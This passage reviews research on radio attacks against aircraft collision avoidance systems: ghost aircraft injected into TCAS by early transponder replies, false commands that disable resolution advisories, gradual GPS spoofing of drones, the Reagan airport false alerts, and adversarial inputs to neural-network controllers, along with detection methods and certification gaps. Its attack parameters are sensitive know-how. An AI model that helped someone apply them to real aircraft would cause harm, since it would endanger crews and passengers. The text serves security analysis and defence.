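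Julian and Kochenderfer also describe an override that repeats the previous advisory whenever the system would reverse a second time. When they allowed for a three-second pilot delay in VCAS, the network could keep reversing between climbing and descending, and they could no longer prove that the aircraft would avoid an NMAC until they added this rule. They did not test such a rule against the repeated left-right reversals that position errors can cause in HCAS. The rule counts past advisories and does not use reported positions, so false readings cannot corrupt its count. However, an attacker could use the one permitted reversal to turn the ownship the wrong way, and the rule would then prevent it from turning back.

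## Attacks on the surveillance and navigation of real aircraft

In the experiments with false observations, the attacker could change a network's inputs directly, but an attacker outside a real aircraft has to change them by radio. The difficulty depends on whether the aircraft measures a quantity itself or relies on another aircraft to report it.

### Where the data come from

TCAS, the ACAS II equipment on today's airliners, finds other aircraft by interrogating them by radio. The other aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers automatically, waits a fixed 128 microseconds and then replies. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, give the formula that turns the total delay ΔT into a distance R, where c is the speed of light:

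R = (c/2)(ΔT − 128 µs)

An array of antennas estimates the direction of the reply. The altitude, by contrast, is simply a number that the other aircraft puts in its reply. Other sources of data differ in how much they measure and how much they accept on trust:

| Source | What it provides | Who determines the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Radio interrogation | Distance, bearing, altitude | The interrogating aircraft measures distance and bearing; the other aircraft reports its altitude |
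| ADS-B broadcast | Position, altitude, velocity | The other aircraft reports everything, taking its position from satellite navigation |
| Remote ID broadcast | A drone's position | The drone reports it, also from satellite navigation |
| Onboard radar | Distance, bearing | The aircraft measures both from an echo |
| Satellite navigation | The ownship's position and speed | The receiver calculates both from satellite signals |

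Transponder replies and ADS-B messages contain nothing that proves who sent them, but airliners have some protection against a false ADS-B position. *Understanding realistic attacks on airborne collision avoidance systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022) explains that the avoidance system at first only listens to other aircraft, but interrogates an intruder directly once it comes close. The measured distance would then not match the false position.

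As Zongo and colleagues point out, radar verifies the positions of airliners, but small drones depend on one another's Remote ID broadcasts. Some large uncrewed aircraft carry their own radar, which can detect aircraft without transponders. None of the attacks described below falsified onboard radar data.

### False alarms in simulated ACAS X

Smith and colleagues examined whether an attacker on the ground could make ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, warn of an aircraft that does not exist. They ran the official reference code for the airliner version on the recorded paths of 6,000 flights near six large airports in Europe and the United States. This version tells crews to climb, descend or level off, and like ACAS Xu, it uses lookup tables rather than a neural network.

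Because the simulated attacker answered each interrogation with the normal delay, the "ghost" aircraft always appeared at the attacker's own distance and bearing, and the attacker could falsify only its altitude. To cause an alarm, the attacker had to be close to the target aircraft's flight path, and the target had to be approaching, so that the distance shrank as it would before a collision.

The ghost also had to be near enough for ACAS X to interrogate it. Horizontally, this happens when

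(r − 3 nautical miles) / closing speed ≤ 60 seconds

where r is the distance. The formula uses a closing speed of at least 6 knots, which makes the shortest limit 3.1 nautical miles. From this limit, Smith and colleagues calculated that aircraft between 2,350 and 13,306 feet are the most exposed. The estimate is cautious, because an aircraft approaching at 240 knots would interrogate the ghost from 7 nautical miles away. In the simulations, 178 of the 2,640 flights that received a resolution advisory neither started nor ended in this band.

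The attacks produced a resolution advisory in 44% of all flights, and in 79% of those that started and ended in the exposed band. Descending aircraft were the easiest targets:

| Flight phase | Flights | Flights with a resolution advisory | Median altitude deviation in those flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | 2,763 | 67.8% | 579 ft |
| Level | 2,103 | 20.1% | 584 ft |
| Climbing | 1,134 | 30.4% | 901 ft |

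To obtain these rates, the program tried many versions of the attack against each flight's complete recorded path and kept the best one. A real attacker would get one attempt and would have to predict the path. A flight counted as a success if the advisory lasted even one second, although the longest advisory in a flight typically lasted 25 seconds. However, the attack could not falsify distance, a restriction that later laboratory work removed.

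The average deviation was 590 feet. Aircraft waiting to land often circle in stacks with 1,000 feet between them, so a deviation that large could leave an aircraft only 410 feet from the next one and set off genuine alarms. Repeated false alarms could also lead crews to disable the system. Smith and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study with 30 pilots, in which crews who suspected a malfunction were likely to limit the system to traffic advisories or put it on standby.

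### Certified TCAS equipment in a shielded laboratory

To make a ghost appear closer than the transmitter, an attacker has to reply before the normal 128-microsecond reply delay has passed. Each microsecond saved shortens the apparent distance by 150 metres. One earlier attempt took 606 milliseconds to reply, thousands of times too long. Longo and colleagues built a system that could reply up to 28 microseconds early, enough for an attacker 4.2 km away to place a ghost at zero distance. Even an instant reply would extend this range only to 19.2 km.

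The researchers tested the attack on certified TCAS equipment from one manufacturer, inside a metal enclosure that kept the signals from escaping. In 25 runs, a ghost aircraft approached from 12 nautical miles at 100 knots. The distance on the cockpit display differed from the intended one by a median of about 125 metres. The traffic advisory came when the ghost was roughly 1,500 metres away, and the resolution advisory at roughly 800 metres. In another 200 runs, the ghost appeared at close range without an approach, and the traffic advisory took up to 10 seconds and the resolution advisory up to 20.

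Longo and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have about an 80% chance of causing a resolution advisory on an aircraft flying at 950 km/h, which covers 4.2 km in 16 seconds. This example is unrealistic for an attacker on the ground, because airliners normally fly that fast only at altitudes of around 10 km, well out of reach. An airliner approaching to land at 250 km/h would take about a minute to cover the same distance. The attack is therefore a greater concern near airports than the example suggests.

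A second attack disabled resolution advisories. Ground stations can send TCAS commands that lower its sensitivity, and the researchers imitated such a station. Every attempt worked immediately and left the equipment giving only traffic advisories. The effect ends after four minutes unless the attacker repeats the command.

The enclosure made both attacks easier than they would be outdoors, because no other aircraft or ground station was using the frequencies. An attacker near a busy airport would have to pick out one aircraft's interrogations from many others and transmit with enough power to reach it. The attacker would also need to know the aircraft's precise position to inject a convincing ghost.

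On 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released an advisory about both weaknesses, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025). CISA judged that attackers were unlikely to exploit either one outside a laboratory, and said it knew of no public case. It rated the ghost aircraft attack 6.1 out of 10 for severity and offered no mitigation for it. It rated the attack that disables collision avoidance advisories 8.2, but operators can prevent that attack by moving to ACAS X or upgrading the transponder.

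The advisory's text describes both attacks as highly complex, but it scores the second one's complexity as low, which fits the laboratory results better. The advisory also calls the weaknesses "not exploitable remotely". This presumably means that an attacker has to be within radio range, since neither attack requires access to the aircraft.

### The false alerts near Reagan airport

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after the advisory, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received TCAS warnings about an aircraft that none of them could see. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from recorded radio calls and messages that aircraft broadcast automatically during a resolution advisory.

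The alerts continued on and off for three hours. They affected ten aircraft, eight of which received resolution advisories, and three crews broke off their landings. The advisories told crews to descend, although two of them listed the receiving aircraft's altitude as only about 1,200 feet. The ghost appeared at a median distance of 370 metres, usually ahead and to the left. Of the 110 broadcast messages, 106 gave it the same altitude.

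The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a counter-drone system. U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson relayed this finding in an April 2025 letter to the responsible departments. According to the letter, the Secret Service had activated the system at a nearby military site, outside the limits it had agreed with the FAA and without notifying the agency. The letter lists ten resolution advisories in the first week of March, including some on Coast Guard aircraft, which may explain why its total is higher than the eight aircraft in the reconstruction.

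Senator Ted Cruz had given a similar account at a hearing in late March, blaming tests by the Secret Service and the Navy. He said the Navy had used the same frequency band as TCAS despite an FAA warning. DroneXL (2025) reported that the FAA's acting administrator confirmed this. Flying reported that the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the region that day. The denial and the FAA's finding can both be true if the Secret Service was operating the system rather than testing it, and House members asked in their letter which it was doing.

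Longo and colleagues (2026) argue that the alerts are consistent with someone deliberately injecting a ghost aircraft. The ghost behaved like an older type of transponder that reports only altitude. The researchers drew a circle around each aircraft, with a radius equal to the ghost's greatest reported distance. If a fixed transmitter had replied with the normal delay, the circles would have met at its location, but they had no point in common. The researchers therefore favour a ground transmitter that replied early. They built one and, in a shielded test, used it to reduce a ghost's apparent distance by 1.9 km.

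The constant altitude is good evidence that the false signal was structured rather than random noise. The evidence for early replies is less complete. If a transmitter always replied early by the same amount, every measured distance would be too short by the same amount, and adding the missing distance back should make the circles meet. Checking this would test the explanation better than showing that the uncorrected circles do not meet.

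The reconstruction also does not establish that anyone meant to deceive airliners. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that a counter-drone system might create ghosts to keep drones out of protected airspace, and that locating a transmitter does not identify who is responsible. The incident still undermines CISA's assessment in one respect, because a transmitter outside any laboratory caused false resolution advisories on several airliners.

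### Satellite navigation interference

Interference with satellite navigation is far more common. Jamming drowns out the genuine signals so the receiver cannot determine its position, while spoofing gives it a false one. The incident database of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, recorded 193% more spoofing incidents and 67% more jamming incidents in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*.

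A year earlier, Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) had quoted IATA's director general as saying that spoofing incidents rose by 500% between 2023 and 2024. If both figures used the same measure, 100 incidents in 2023 would have become 600 in 2024 and 293 in 2025, so spoofing would have roughly halved between 2024 and 2025. But one figure may be a count of incidents and the other a rate per flight. Both show a large increase since 2023, but it is unclear from them whether spoofing was still increasing in 2025.

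Absolute numbers vary even more. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) cites 36,253 interference events that the UN's civil aviation agency recorded from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. It also cites a working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. IATA (2026) put worldwide traffic in 2024 at 37.9 million flights, so 41,000 would be about 1.3% of an average month's flights. The working group's estimate is more than twenty times the UN agency's monthly average, even though it covers only spoofing. The most likely reason is that many spoofed flights never led to a recorded event.

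On 9 November 2026, a GPS disruption affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands, according to *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026). The suspected cause was jamming rather than spoofing. In the same month, the US Government Accountability Office's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* concluded that attacks on aviation communications had delayed flights and that the FAA needed to do more to prevent them.

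When spoofing succeeds, the false position affects more than the navigation display. ADS-B takes its position from the satellite receiver, so the aircraft broadcasts the error to controllers and other traffic. A digital signature would not expose the error, because the message does come from the aircraft it names. In the cockpit, a terrain warning system that compares the false position with its map may issue a pull-up warning when there is no high ground nearby. TCAS still measures the correct distance to other aircraft, because it times their replies and does not need either aircraft's position.

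An attacker can also broadcast ADS-B messages for an aircraft that does not exist. Longo and colleagues noted in 2024 that laboratory attacks on ADS-B had succeeded before any on TCAS. Signing ADS-B messages would help against this attack, because the attacker could not sign as a genuine aircraft.

None of these incidents involved a learned avoidance system. The false advisories at Reagan airport came from TCAS, which is rule-based. The learned systems in the experiments are research prototypes, so attackers have had little opportunity to target one in service.

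### Gradual takeover of a drone's position

In a gradual takeover, the attacker first sends false signals that match the genuine ones, so the reported position stays correct when the receiver starts to follow the false signals. The attacker then slowly shifts the reported position away from the true one, because comparing successive positions would reveal a sudden jump.

Suppose the false position drifts by 0.5 metres per second. A check that compares each reading with the position expected from the previous one would find a difference of only 0.5 metres, which is within the normal error of an ordinary satellite receiver. After two minutes, the reported position would be wrong by 60 metres, the largest position error that Zongo and colleagues allowed in their simulations.

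Inertial sensors, which track movement without outside signals, may not reveal this drift on a small drone. If an accelerometer has a constant error b, the position calculated from it is wrong by

½bt²

after t seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, grows to 72 metres in two minutes. The drone could not tell whether the satellite receiver or its own sensor was at fault. Better sensors would leave the attacker less room, but they add cost and weight.

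A false drift can also move the drone itself. An autopilot following a route responds to an apparent drift to the left by steering right. The drone then leaves its route while its reported position stays on the route, and its neighbours receive a Remote ID broadcast that looks normal.

Misleading several drones at once is harder. A receiver calculates its position from differences in the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If all the false signals come from one antenna, a drone farther away receives every signal later by the same amount, so the differences do not change. Every drone that follows the signals calculates the same position, wherever it really is. They would all appear to have collided to a system that relies on Remote ID.

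Zongo and colleagues cite field tests in which spoofing succeeded 5 to 40% of the time. Such rates depend heavily on what counts as success, because making a receiver lose its true position is much easier than leading it along a chosen path.

### Ways to detect false data

A false reading is easiest to detect when a second source measures the same quantity by a different method. The table lists possible checks for each attack.

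| Attack | Setting | How long it lasted or could last | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost with a false altitude | ACAS X simulation | Typically 25 seconds of continuous advisory | No matching aircraft on ground radar; strong transmissions on a reserved frequency |
| Ghost with a false distance and altitude | Laboratory, certified TCAS | Up to 20 seconds before the resolution advisory | A signal that arrives from the wrong vertical angle |
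| False command from a "ground station" | Laboratory, certified TCAS | Four minutes per command | A change of mode on the cockpit display |
| Ghost near Reagan airport | In service | Three hours, on and off | No matching aircraft on radar or in sight; bearings from several aircraft that point to one place |
| False satellite signals | In service on airliners; field tests on drones | As long as the receiver follows them | Disagreement with radar, inertial sensors or measured distances; several aircraft reporting the same position |
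| Invented ADS-B aircraft | Laboratory | As long as the attacker transmits | Arrival times that do not fit the reported position |

The Reagan alerts show how a check on a signal's vertical angle could work. One pilot described the ghost as 600 feet above the aircraft. At a distance of 370 metres, a real aircraft's signal would arrive from about 30 degrees above the horizontal. A signal from a transmitter on the ground 2 km away would reach an aircraft at 1,200 feet from about 10 degrees below the horizontal. With a suitable antenna, the system could tell these apart and reject the ghost before it told the crew to descend.

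Ground stations can check ADS-B positions by comparing when a message reaches different receivers. If it reaches one receiver 20 microseconds before another, the sender is 6 km closer to the first. Several such comparisons give the sender's position. This can expose both invented aircraft and genuine aircraft broadcasting a spoofed position. Small errors are harder to catch, because a shift of 60 metres changes the difference in arrival times between two receivers by at most 0.4 microseconds.

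Another option is to listen for the attacker's transmissions, but Smith and colleagues estimate that receivers would have to cover about 3,000 square kilometres around an airport. To reduce the cost, they suggest using their simulator to find where an attack would do the most harm and putting the receivers there.

A more thorough remedy would change the radio protocol. The 2024 study by Longo and colleagues mentions distance bounding, in which each reply depends on an unpredictable part of the question. An attacker could not send a correct reply before receiving that part, which would limit how much closer a ghost could appear. But aircraft with new equipment would still have to avoid aircraft with old transponders, so an attacker could imitate an older aircraft. The ghost near Reagan airport appeared to have an old transponder.

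To locate the attacker's transmitter, the 2026 study by Longo and colleagues instead uses data that aircraft already broadcast. During a resolution advisory about an intruder with an older transponder, the aircraft broadcasts the intruder's distance and bearing. The method starts with many possible transmitter locations and gives more weight to those that fit each new message. In simulations of the type of attack they suspect occurred at Reagan airport, the median location error was 855 metres.

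With the real data, the method placed the transmitter about 890 metres from the centre of a restricted zone near the approach path. Longo and colleagues give the zone a likelihood of 94.1%, but this is relative to the single best location and is not the probability that the transmitter was there. They also report that two encounters within the first 40 minutes were enough to narrow the search to 4.3 square kilometres. The confidence level for that area is only 33%, so a search team would probably have had to look beyond it.

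The method cannot locate a ghost that imitates a modern transponder, because the broadcast then identifies the intruder without giving its distance or bearing. Longo and colleagues propose a new message that would give the distance and bearing of every intruder and also report traffic advisories, which aircraft do not broadcast today.

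## Whether the attacker assumed in the experiments is realistic

A radio attacker transmits signals, and the aircraft's equipment turns them into positions, headings and speeds. In most experiments on learned avoidance systems, the attacker bypasses that equipment and writes numbers directly into the network's input. How much the results matter for real aircraft depends on whether someone outside the aircraft could produce the same numbers.

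### What each attacker needs

The last row of this table describes the simulated radio attack on ACAS X, which uses lookup tables. It shows what an attacker can do using only radio.

| Experiment | Knowledge of the system | Values the attacker falsifies | Largest error | Duration and timing | Checks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one free-flying aircraft | Full network | All 20 inputs, including the ownship's target | 0.03 in scaled units | About a quarter of steps, chosen from the network's own values | None |
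| Kashyap and colleagues, one ACAS Xu advisory | Full network | One to five inputs | 5, unit not given | One decision | A limit on each change |
| Backward search for collisions, ACAS Xu networks | Full network | Distance, bearing and relative heading | 385 ft and 2.3° | Most seconds of the encounter, with a new error each time | None |
| Attacking drone, ACAS Xu | Practice in a simulator | None | None | Whole encounter | Readings are true |
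| Zongo and colleagues, drone traffic | The policy's value network | Position, speed and heading of every aircraft in view | 60 m, 2 m/s and 5° | Random seconds | None |
| Zongo and Wei, drone traffic | None | Position and speed of every aircraft in view | 60 m and 2 m/s | Every second | None |
| Smith and colleagues, ACAS X for airliners | Reference code | Altitude of an invented aircraft | No fixed limit | Tens of seconds | The standard's own processing |

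An attacker may find it hard to learn the details of a collision avoidance system's network, as Kashyap and colleagues concede, but easier to learn those of a delivery drone's. In the simulation by Zongo and colleagues, every drone runs the same policy, so an attacker who extracted it from one captured drone would have the whole fleet's policy.

Every attack that alters readings also assumes exact knowledge of the true ones. In the formula o = s + δ, the attacker chooses the perturbation δ knowing the true reading s. A real attacker would have to estimate s from outside, for instance from the aircraft's broadcasts, and any mistake in the estimate could shift the false reading. This matters most for the smallest perturbations, which only just move the reading across a border between advisories. If the attacker's estimate is off by a random amount, about half of those readings will stay on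 the safe side. The attacker has to aim further past the border, so the smallest perturbation that works in practice is larger than the smallest one a search can find.

Setting each input separately is harder still. The adversary in Zongo and colleagues' experiments can choose up to 24 numbers at once: two coordinates, a speed and a heading for each of six aircraft. Someone who spoofs a single drone's satellite receiver controls only that drone's position and speed, and the false position shifts all its neighbours by the same amount relative to it. Zongo and Wei simulate an attack that makes two drones look farther apart by shifting both. To do this, a spoofer would have to send each receiver a different false signal so that the two positions shift in opposite directions.

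An attacker can falsify both distance and bearing by broadcasting one false ADS-B position. Aircraft that interrogate their neighbours are harder to deceive because they measure bearing themselves. An attacker could change that measurement only by moving the transmitter, and Smith and colleagues point out that no attacker could move it fast enough. The ACAS Xu networks are more sensitive to bearing than to any other input.

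An experiment on a different system gives some idea of how much this restriction matters. Kashyap and colleagues also attacked a network that sets insulin doses from 74 readings. When they could alter any two readings, 2,369 of 542,901 attempts (0.4%) succeeded. When they could alter all 74 within the same limits, all 201 attempts succeeded, even though success required a dose error twice as large.

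A persistent error, by contrast, is easy to achieve by radio, because a receiver stays wrong for as long as it follows a false signal. But the attacker loses the ability to choose a new error every second, an ability that both the backward search and the gradient attacks assume.

The attacker probably does not need access to the network to time the attack well, either. Wang and colleagues used the controller's safety values to pick the best moments, but Smith and colleagues found that their attack tended to work best when the invented aircraft crossed the target's altitude as the target passed over the transmitter, a condition that depends only on geometry.

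### The sceptical case

A sceptic could doubt that an attacker would have the necessary equipment. According to Smith and colleagues, attacking transponder-based collision avoidance takes a software-defined radio, custom software, an amplifier and antenna that can transmit at 500 watts, and a way to keep the antenna pointed at the aircraft. The radio is cheap, but the amplifier and antenna work on restricted frequencies and are unlikely to be on general sale. Even with this equipment, the attacker cannot fully control the target's flight, because the system determines whether the aircraft climbs or descends, and other aircraft nearby manoeuvre in response.

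Between the antenna and the avoidance logic there is usually a tracking filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction from earlier ones. A simple version is

new estimate = prediction + 0.2 × (reading − prediction)

Suppose the filter, which is invented for illustration, predicts the motion correctly and an attacker falsifies the position by 60 metres. A single false reading moves the estimate by only 12 metres. If the 60-metre error alternates between opposite directions, the estimate settles to within about 7 metres of the truth. Attacks that choose a new direction every second would lose most of their effect before they reached the network. None of the network experiments in the table includes such a filter, whereas Smith and colleagues sent their false messages through the standard's reference code.

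The most damaging objection is that the attacker may not need to keep the changes small. In image recognition, a perturbation has to be small so that a person looking at the picture doesn't notice it, but no one looks at the numbers inside an avoidance system in that way. An attacker who can falsify a position by 60 metres can perhaps falsify it by 6 kilometres, or invent an aircraft, and a large enough falsification will mislead any system that relies on the data. Smith and colleagues used invented aircraft to mislead a set of tables that was working as designed, and the false alerts near Reagan airport misled human crews.

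A rough calculation suggests that even a simple geometric rule could fail under errors as small as those that defeat the ACAS Xu networks. Suppose the ownship flies at 800 feet per second, an intruder approaches head-on at 500, and the rule is to turn hard away from the side on which the intruder will pass. A bearing error of 2.3 degrees shifts the predicted passing point sideways by 4% of the distance:

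predicted miss = true miss ± 0.04 × distance

At a range of 10,000 feet, the attacker can make the rule turn the wrong way whenever the true miss is under 400 feet. One second of turning at 3 degrees per second changes the miss by about 320 feet, so the attacker can reverse the turn each second and keep the two aircraft nearly head-on. At a range of 4,000 feet, the miss is still under 160 feet and about three seconds remain. A correct turn in that time moves the ownship only about 200 feet, so the aircraft pass within 360 feet of each other, which is an NMAC under the 500-foot definition.

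This rule has no memory, and a version that kept its first choice of direction would resist the attack better. But the calculation suggests that small false readings can also lead systems without neural networks into a collision.

### The case for taking the attacks seriously

The argument that attackers can simply falsify the data by a larger amount works well for causing false alarms, but less well for hiding a real aircraft. If an intruder's reported position suddenly jumps by 6 kilometres, a tracker will probably reject the report or start a second track, and the report will not match any independent measurement. An attacker who wants the system to ignore a real intruder therefore has to shift its reported position gradually.

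The same filter that suppresses erratic errors lets steady ones through. If the false reading stays 60 metres off in one direction, the estimate is wrong by 12 metres after one second and 54 metres after ten. Gradually taking over a satellite receiver produces such steady errors, but the random attacks of Zongo and colleagues leave them out. The experiments therefore overstate how freely an attacker using a radio could choose the error each second and, in some cases, understate how long the attacker could keep it steady.

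A policy may not stay secret for long. Wang and colleagues have published their project's source code, and the study of gradually stronger attacks assumed an attacker who copies a policy by watching it. Some attackers don't need the weights. Smith and colleagues found their best attacks by running the reference code repeatedly, adjusting only the attacker's position, the invented aircraft's vertical speed and when it crossed the target's altitude. They restarted from random settings whenever the search stopped improving. The same approach would work on a purchased drone if its owner could feed it simulated traffic.

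Worst-case tests are also useful when there is no attacker. If no sequence of errors within a bound can cause an NMAC, natural errors within that bound cannot cause one either, whatever their distribution. The 60-metre bound of Zongo and colleagues, for example, is the top of the range of natural satellite positioning errors in city streets. The safety analysis by Julian and Kochenderfer used 5% position errors in this way to represent ordinary sensor error, although including them made the calculation of possible advisories take about a hundred times as long.

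This benefit requires a method that cannot miss the worst case, such as the backward search from a given collision state, so gradient attacks do not provide it. The inference also works in only one direction, because finding a harmful sequence does not show how often it would occur naturally.

The sceptical case is strong for an airliner that measures distance and bearing itself, since an attacker has little control over the inputs that matter most. Small drones that rely on each other's Remote ID broadcasts measure neither, so they are more exposed. An attacking drone that diverts its target by flying close to it avoids the radio problem entirely, but it needs to be fast and agile.

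### Feeding the same false data to a network and a table

Much of the dispute comes down to whether a network is easier to mislead than the method it would replace. To find out, researchers could feed the same false data to both and compare the damage. Let M(c, a) be the number of NMACs per 10,000 encounters with controller c under attack a, and let a = 0 mean accurate data. The extra vulnerability that comes from using network N instead of table T is

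[M(N, a) − M(N, 0)] − [M(T, a) − M(T, 0)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack raises the network's count from 1 to 300 and the table's from 1 to 280. The extra vulnerability is then 20, and about 93% of the added danger would remain if the designers went back to the table. If the table's count rose only to 10, the network would be the main problem.

The choice of attack could bias the comparison between the network and the table. False readings computed against the network exploit the places where it switches between advisories, so they may fail against the table, just as an attack on one network can fail against another. A fair test would compute one attack against each system and try both attacks on both systems. The backward search would suit this test because it needs only the smallest change in the readings that produces a given advisory. For a table that rounds readings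 to the nearest grid point, that change is the distance to the nearest cell holding the advisory, which is simpler to find than the smallest change for a network.

None of the experiments in the table above makes this comparison, although several studies cover parts of it:

- Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen compared the ACAS Xu networks with their table under random sensor noise and found almost equal NMAC rates, but random noise seldom produces a harmful sequence.
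- Smith and colleagues fed false data to tables but not to networks.
- The backward search fed false data to networks but not to tables.
- Zongo and Wei tested a hand-designed rule on false data, but only as an override that usually left the learned policy's commands alone.

A proper test is possible with published materials. Julian and Kochenderfer released the software that generates both the tables and the networks for HCAS, and Christensen and colleagues have since released HCAS networks that agree with the table at almost every grid point. Because they agree so closely, large false readings would probably do similar harm to the table and the networks. Tiny errors that exploit the few disagreements are more likely to affect them differently.

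A DRL conflict resolver does not approximate an existing lookup table, so it has to be compared with a geometric method or a planner. Wang and colleagues compared four learned controllers with one another, and Zongo and colleagues compared two learned policies. Zongo and Wei leave for future work a comparison with filters based on reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a collision is unavoidable.

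### What is in service

The standardised ACAS Xu uses tables. Christensen and colleagues describe the version in the European and US standards (ED-275 and DO-386) as based on Q-values from a Markov decision process, and they treat neural networks as a research proposal for compressing those values.

In 2017 Gopinath and colleagues wrote that the FAA was exploring a version of ACAS Xu built from 45 neural networks. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) still called the networks an alternative design and noted that no one had proved they would prevent every collision. By then, the US standards committee had developed the table-based controller.

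Manufacturers still have a reason to replace the tables with networks, because the tables need so much memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that embedding even the reduced horizontal table would take at least 4 gibibytes, roughly eight times what current flight management computers offer. The full standard covers a range of states up to 10,000 times larger than the HCAS and VCAS tables they compressed. An attack on the 45 prototype networks is therefore evidence about a design that manufacturers could adopt rather than about the equipment that aircraft carry under the standard.

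The DRL resolvers in these experiments controlled only simulated traffic, and Wang and colleagues say the next step for theirs is more realistic simulation. The drone policies are closer to commercial use. Zongo and colleagues note that Zipline and Wing already deliver packages beyond the operator's line of sight with FAA authorisation, and they argue that such services will need automatic separation as they grow. They present reinforcement learning as a candidate for that task but do not say that these companies use it.

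### What regulators ask of a learned system

Both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have issued initial guidance on certifying machine learning. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, EASA's concept paper asks an applicant to do three things that bear on false readings:

- put a number on how far performance may drop on data outside the training set
- verify the trained model against a formal specification
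- show that its behaviour is stable and robust across its whole operational design domain, including edge and corner cases

Whether the third request covers an attack depends largely on how the applicant defines the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. If an applicant states that position errors may reach 60 metres, evidence of robustness has to extend to errors of that size, and the worst-case methods described above would supply it. If the stated domain contains only normal sensor noise, a spoofed position can fall outside it, and a system could meet the objective without anyone having tested it against false data.

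The second request has a similar gap. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the specification for an ACAS X network, so they consider the network fully verified if it always agrees with the table. As with the safety net, this agreement does not protect against a false reading.

Ordinary software assurance will not fill these gaps for collision avoidance. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have applied the conventional process to machine learning up to design assurance level C, the middle of five levels, for selected uses such as classifying runway signs. More critical functions need new methods, and a joint European and US working group is preparing a standard, AS6983, for them.

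A regulator who demands proof might also prefer a defence that works less well. Zongo and Wei point out that their command filter has a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the policy does, while their far more effective input filter has none. The command filter's guarantee still depends on assumptions that an attacker can break.

The obvious security remedy is to authenticate the radio messages, but Smith and colleagues explain why this would be slow. Engineers would have to redesign parts of both the transponder protocol and ACAS X, then standardise, certify and install the new versions while keeping them compatible with existing aircraft. Authentication also creates a safety problem, because if a system ignored every aircraft whose identity it could not verify, a lost or delayed message could make it ignore a real aircraft on a collision course.
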